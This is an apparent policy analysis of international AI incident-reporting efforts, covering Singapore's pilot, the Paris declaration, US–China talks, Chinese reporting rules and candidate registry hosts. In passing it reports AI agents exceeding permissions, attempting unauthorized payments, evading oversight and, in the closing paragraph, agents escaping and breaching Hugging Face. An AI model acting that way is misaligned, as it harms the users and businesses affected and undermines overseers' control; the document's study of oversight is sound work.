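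The pilot differs from existing rules mainly in who would report. Wong pointed out that current knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although governments and businesses that use the models also run into serious failures and near misses, many of which trigger no reporting duty. Singapore's digital minister had described the same problem for countries that import their AI. When a system fails, policymakers may have little idea how it works, or how anyone decided who could use it (Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*). Two weeks before Wong's proposal, countries at a closed-door meeting in Singapore had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to report cyberattacks that use AI faster, according to Ng (2026), in *Singapore International Cyber Week*.

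Pooling reports matters more for users than for developers, because each user sees few failures. Suppose an agent exceeds its permissions in one task out of 50,000, and users in a small country give it 100,000 tasks a month. It will fail there about twice a month. If users recognise and report one failure in ten, the national authority will receive one report every five months, which could be dismissed as chance. Ten such countries together would receive two reports a month, enough for an analyst to suspect a pattern.

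However, users usually cannot see the cause of a failure. If a hospital in Singapore and a bank in Oslo report odd behaviour in the same week, only the developer may be able to tell whether one fault explains both. The pilot's form would need the model's name and version and the time of the event, so that a developer could match reports to its own logs. The OECD's framework makes the name and date optional.

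Wong did not list any categories. Participants could take them from the OECD, the US federal guidance on control incidents, or developers. In September OpenAI introduced a framework, along with six reports, for disclosing misaligned behaviour such as new ways for models to act without authorisation, coordinate with other models or evade oversight. These categories describe what the model did, which a developer can see in its records. A user is more likely to know what went wrong at work, for example that an invoice went to the wrong supplier. The pilot would probably need one field for the model's behaviour and another for what went wrong as a result.

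The proposal has no confirmed members. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) notes that the Finnish and Norwegian statement did not say that the other countries had accepted the pilot or that it would start. Wong also said that any exchange should respect legitimate security and commercial sensitivities. Participants would still have to agree what those are, and a broad definition could leave little to exchange.

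### The Paris declaration

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video. The resulting *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) contains more on incidents than the other three efforts, but its promises vary in strength. The signatories "agree" to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. Developers "commit" to mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. Policymakers "commit" to confidential channels for whistleblowers.

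The signatories only "recognize the value" of aligning their arrangements for incident classification, the most important issue for a registry. They use the same phrase for sharing timely information on three kinds of event: serious cyber incidents, AI control incidents, and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". The first two resemble the division in the US guidance of October, although the declaration does not define either. The third could cover a near miss, a worrying test result or an employee's warning. The signatories also recognise the value of exploring whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help and what its scope could be, so they have not yet decided to build one.

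The list of signatories depends on which official page one reads.

| | Canadian list, 9 November | Dutch list, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway | The same six, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Cohere, Sakana AI, Domyn, Black Forest Labs | The same, without Sakana AI |
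| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None listed |

The Canadian list comes from the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which stated that new signatures were still arriving. Neither page explains why Sakana AI, a Japanese company, appears on one list and not the other. The Canadian text also leaves verification out of the areas that need immediate results, while the Dutch text and the French one, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include it.

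The Paris Call added three important countries, Britain, France and Japan, which had not signed the September call. Germany, Spain, the European Commission and Singapore had signed in September but are on neither Paris list. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions without signing. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

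Britain may take the work further. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China.

### The US–China talks

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May to start talks on AI. In July the consultant Paul Triolo expected the two sides to seek agreement at their first meeting on "basic terms, like what defines a frontier AI model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Neither government has published such a definition.

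By September, the planned agenda was more practical. Chen's sources said that the United States wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and had suggested that American and Chinese laboratories "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. A Treasury spokesperson denied that any meeting was planned. US officials then announced plans for an incident line on AI risk before the two presidents met in Washington in late September, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, in *Before the first AI crisis*).

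An incident line needs less agreement than a registry, because an official can call about an emergency without first classifying it. The two governments would still have to settle who answers, what justifies a call and whether the other side must reply. If both logged the calls in the same few fields, the logs would be the start of a shared record. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Reuters that a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important start, even if the talks achieved little else.

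Agreeing on a definition of "frontier" would be harder, partly because of US concerns about Chinese models. US officials fear a Chinese model that can match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, and they accuse the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable to help make its K3 model. A definition based on training compute could miss both, since distillation saves compute and most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP. A definition based on capability would cover them, but each government would have to accept the other's tests or let a third party run the tests.

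### Two events under the four efforts

The four efforts overlap less than their similar language suggests. Suppose a bank's AI agent tries to make an unauthorized payment and a spending limit blocks it. Separately, an unreleased model passes a test of dangerous hacking ability, and nothing goes wrong.

| Effort | The bank's near miss | The unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| September call | Only if "serious" includes near misses | States might meet, once they have an institution and a threshold |
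| Singapore's pilot | Yes, and the bank could report it | Probably not, since nothing failed |
| Paris declaration | Perhaps, as a precursor signal | Perhaps, as a precursor signal |
| US–China line | Unlikely | Unclear |

Only Singapore's proposal clearly covers the first event, and none of the four texts clearly covers the second. The developer's home government might know about the second event under national rules, but the texts don't oblige it to tell anyone abroad.

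### American objections

The US government objects to international bodies having authority over AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by such bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He argued that heavy regulation stifles innovation and concentrates power. In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay cast the only two votes in the General Assembly against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, which has no regulatory power. The American delegate said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate.

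The administration has promoted the same view elsewhere. At a G20 innovation meeting in early September 2026, it urged members to avoid making rules for AI, and both it and China signed the Carolina Principles, which discourage AI-specific regulation. Trump called the companies' accord of 29 September "morally binding" self-regulation, and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, stressed that it was voluntary, according to *Donald Trump affirme que les leaders du secteur de l'IA ont signé*. Google and Meta joined that accord (Le Monde Informatique's *Les géants de la tech et Trump signent un accord*) but not the Paris declaration, while OpenAI and Anthropic signed both.

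A registry doesn't control anything, so the objection does not apply to it directly. The administration is itself designing a process for reporting incidents to the federal government, and it proposed the line to China. Its objection seems to be more about who decides than about whether companies should report. But American officials could reasonably suspect that a record of frontier models would later become a list of models to restrict. Russia raised a similar concern about the UN arms register. A registry would be more likely to get American reports if it were separate from any institution that could "convene states", the part of the September call most likely to look like control.

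### China's proposals and reporting rules

China says it favours international governance of AI, with the UN at its centre. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. The action plan China published alongside the proposal calls for sharing information about threats and building mechanisms for emergency response. However, a Chinese-hosted organisation would obviously struggle to attract the United States, and the plan does not define "threat".

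Chinese officials have also become more open about loss of control. In late August 2026 the country's internet regulator publicly warned of "extreme AI loss of control risks", Chen reported. At about the same time, a blog affiliated with state media insisted that any limits on frontier AI should apply equally to Chinese and American models. Chinese participants preparing for the talks worried that the United States did not regulate its most advanced models enough. This concern is hard to reconcile with China's signature on the Carolina Principles, unless China regards the principles as a gesture towards Washington that does not affect its own laws.

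China's domestic rules require very fast reports. Under cybersecurity measures in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report a sufficiently serious incident within one hour, and most other network operators within four. A leak of more than a million people's personal information qualifies, for example. California, by comparison, gives frontier developers 15 days to report.

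These rules also differ from SB 53 in who must report. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese website, the site's operator would have to report the damage done to its network, whereas SB 53 places the duty on the agent's developer. China's rule for generative AI does apply to providers, but it concerns illegal content. An agent that escaped a test and damaged nothing might fall under neither Chinese rule.

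A shared registry could still use Chinese reports if it recorded who filed each one and whether it was preliminary. A report written after an hour will often have the cause wrong. Comparing it with a Californian report written after two weeks would make Chinese incidents seem less well understood than they were, so the registry should compare only final reports.

### Who could host a registry

None of the four texts names a host for the registry. The signatories in Paris mention the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of national AI institutes, but only in connection with evaluation. The September call leaves UN members to choose between existing bodies and a new one.

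| Host | Independence | Membership | Funding | Technical skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Answers to member governments | 38 countries, including the US but not China | Members' contributions, larger for larger economies | Strong on definitions and data; does not test frontier models |
| Network of AI institutes | Each institute answers to its own government | Ten founding members, including the US but not China | National budgets | Strongest; several institutes test frontier models |
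| UN scientific panel | 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity | Experts from all regions; the General Assembly appoints them | UN support and voluntary contributions | Expert, but reviews published research |
| New body | Depends on its founding rules | Depends on who joins | Undecided | Would have to recruit |

The OECD has done the most work on categories. In February its secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, described coordinated transparency and incident reporting as the most critical safety infrastructure to build now, according to dig.watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). About 50 countries have adopted the OECD's AI principles, so its influence extends beyond its members. But it has no experience guarding files that describe unpatched weaknesses in frontier models, and China, which is not a member, has little reason to send it such files.

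The institutes have that experience, since they already handle confidential information from developers, but they are weaker on independence. Staff at the American institute were reporting informally to a White House office, and other governments may wonder whether the institute would disclose an embarrassing incident at an American company. The network also has no treaty or legal powers of its own, so each institute can share only what its government allows.

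Neither group includes all the promoters of the autumn proposals. Norway and Finland are in the OECD but Singapore is not, while Singapore was a founding member of the network and Norway was not. Whichever group hosted the pilot would have to include non-members from the start.

The UN panel is the most independent of the existing candidates on paper. Its 40 members serve three-year terms, and no more than two may share a nationality. It is also the only candidate with Chinese members. But the General Assembly created it to summarise existing research in annual reports that do not prescribe policy. It has no inspectors or secure database, and the American vote against its members suggests that the US government would not encourage companies to cooperate. The panel could make good use of a registry's totals without holding the underlying reports.

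On 12 October, Wong called for a new, independent global watchdog that could audit AI systems and gradually tighten its requirements (Zaidi, 2026, *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies*). Its founders could write independence into its rules, for example by funding it for several years at a time so that no member could punish an unwelcome finding by withholding money. But the founders would need years to negotiate, and the United States says it will not accept a watchdog that audits. If the watchdog both collected candid reports and tightened the rules, it would also face the problem that led the FAA to hand its reports to NASA.

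The most practical pilot would probably have the OECD maintain the categories and the institutes hold the confidential reports and exchange short versions of them. This arrangement would not include China, but a separate link, perhaps through the incident line, could pass the same short versions to Beijing if both governments used the same fields.

### Whether voluntary texts can settle anything

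The French safety group CeSIA said that the Paris declaration lacks teeth, and the text supports this criticism. It contains no deadlines or penalties, and it provides no secretariat to monitor whether signatories act. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which a company could satisfy without changing its practices. The signatories did not agree on any shared limits to risk. Voluntary promises can also do harm if a government uses them as a reason not to legislate.

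Singapore argues that a small start can produce agreement where negotiation has not. Lee (2026), in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, reported Singaporean minister Tan Kiat How's view that countries with different approaches to regulation can still find common ground on evaluation and incident reporting. This is plausible, at least for categories. Suppose six countries each classify the same 30 past incidents. They agree on 21 and split on nine, seven of which involve an attempt that a control had blocked. One ruling on how to classify blocked attempts would settle most of the disagreement. The countries would need a common form and someone to write down the ruling, but no treaty or penalties.

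Legal force matters much more for getting the reports. A developer that fears a lawsuit will not volunteer its worst incident, even if six governments offer a good reporting form, and a pilot without the American and Chinese governments could not compel the companies that train most frontier models. Users can fill part of this gap. A government can collect reports of near misses from its own ministries and hospitals without any developer's permission, and it can require reporting in its contracts to buy AI. A speaker at the New Delhi session where Cormann appeared argued that middle powers can use their pooled resources and market influence in this way to shape AI safety (dig.watch).

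Neither method would reveal an incident inside a laboratory if it affected no customers. The Hugging Face breach became public because the agents attacked a company that noticed. If they had escaped and left no trace outside OpenAI, a user-based pilot would have recorded nothing, and the Paris signatories, who are interested in precursor signals, would have received one only if OpenAI had chosen to send it.
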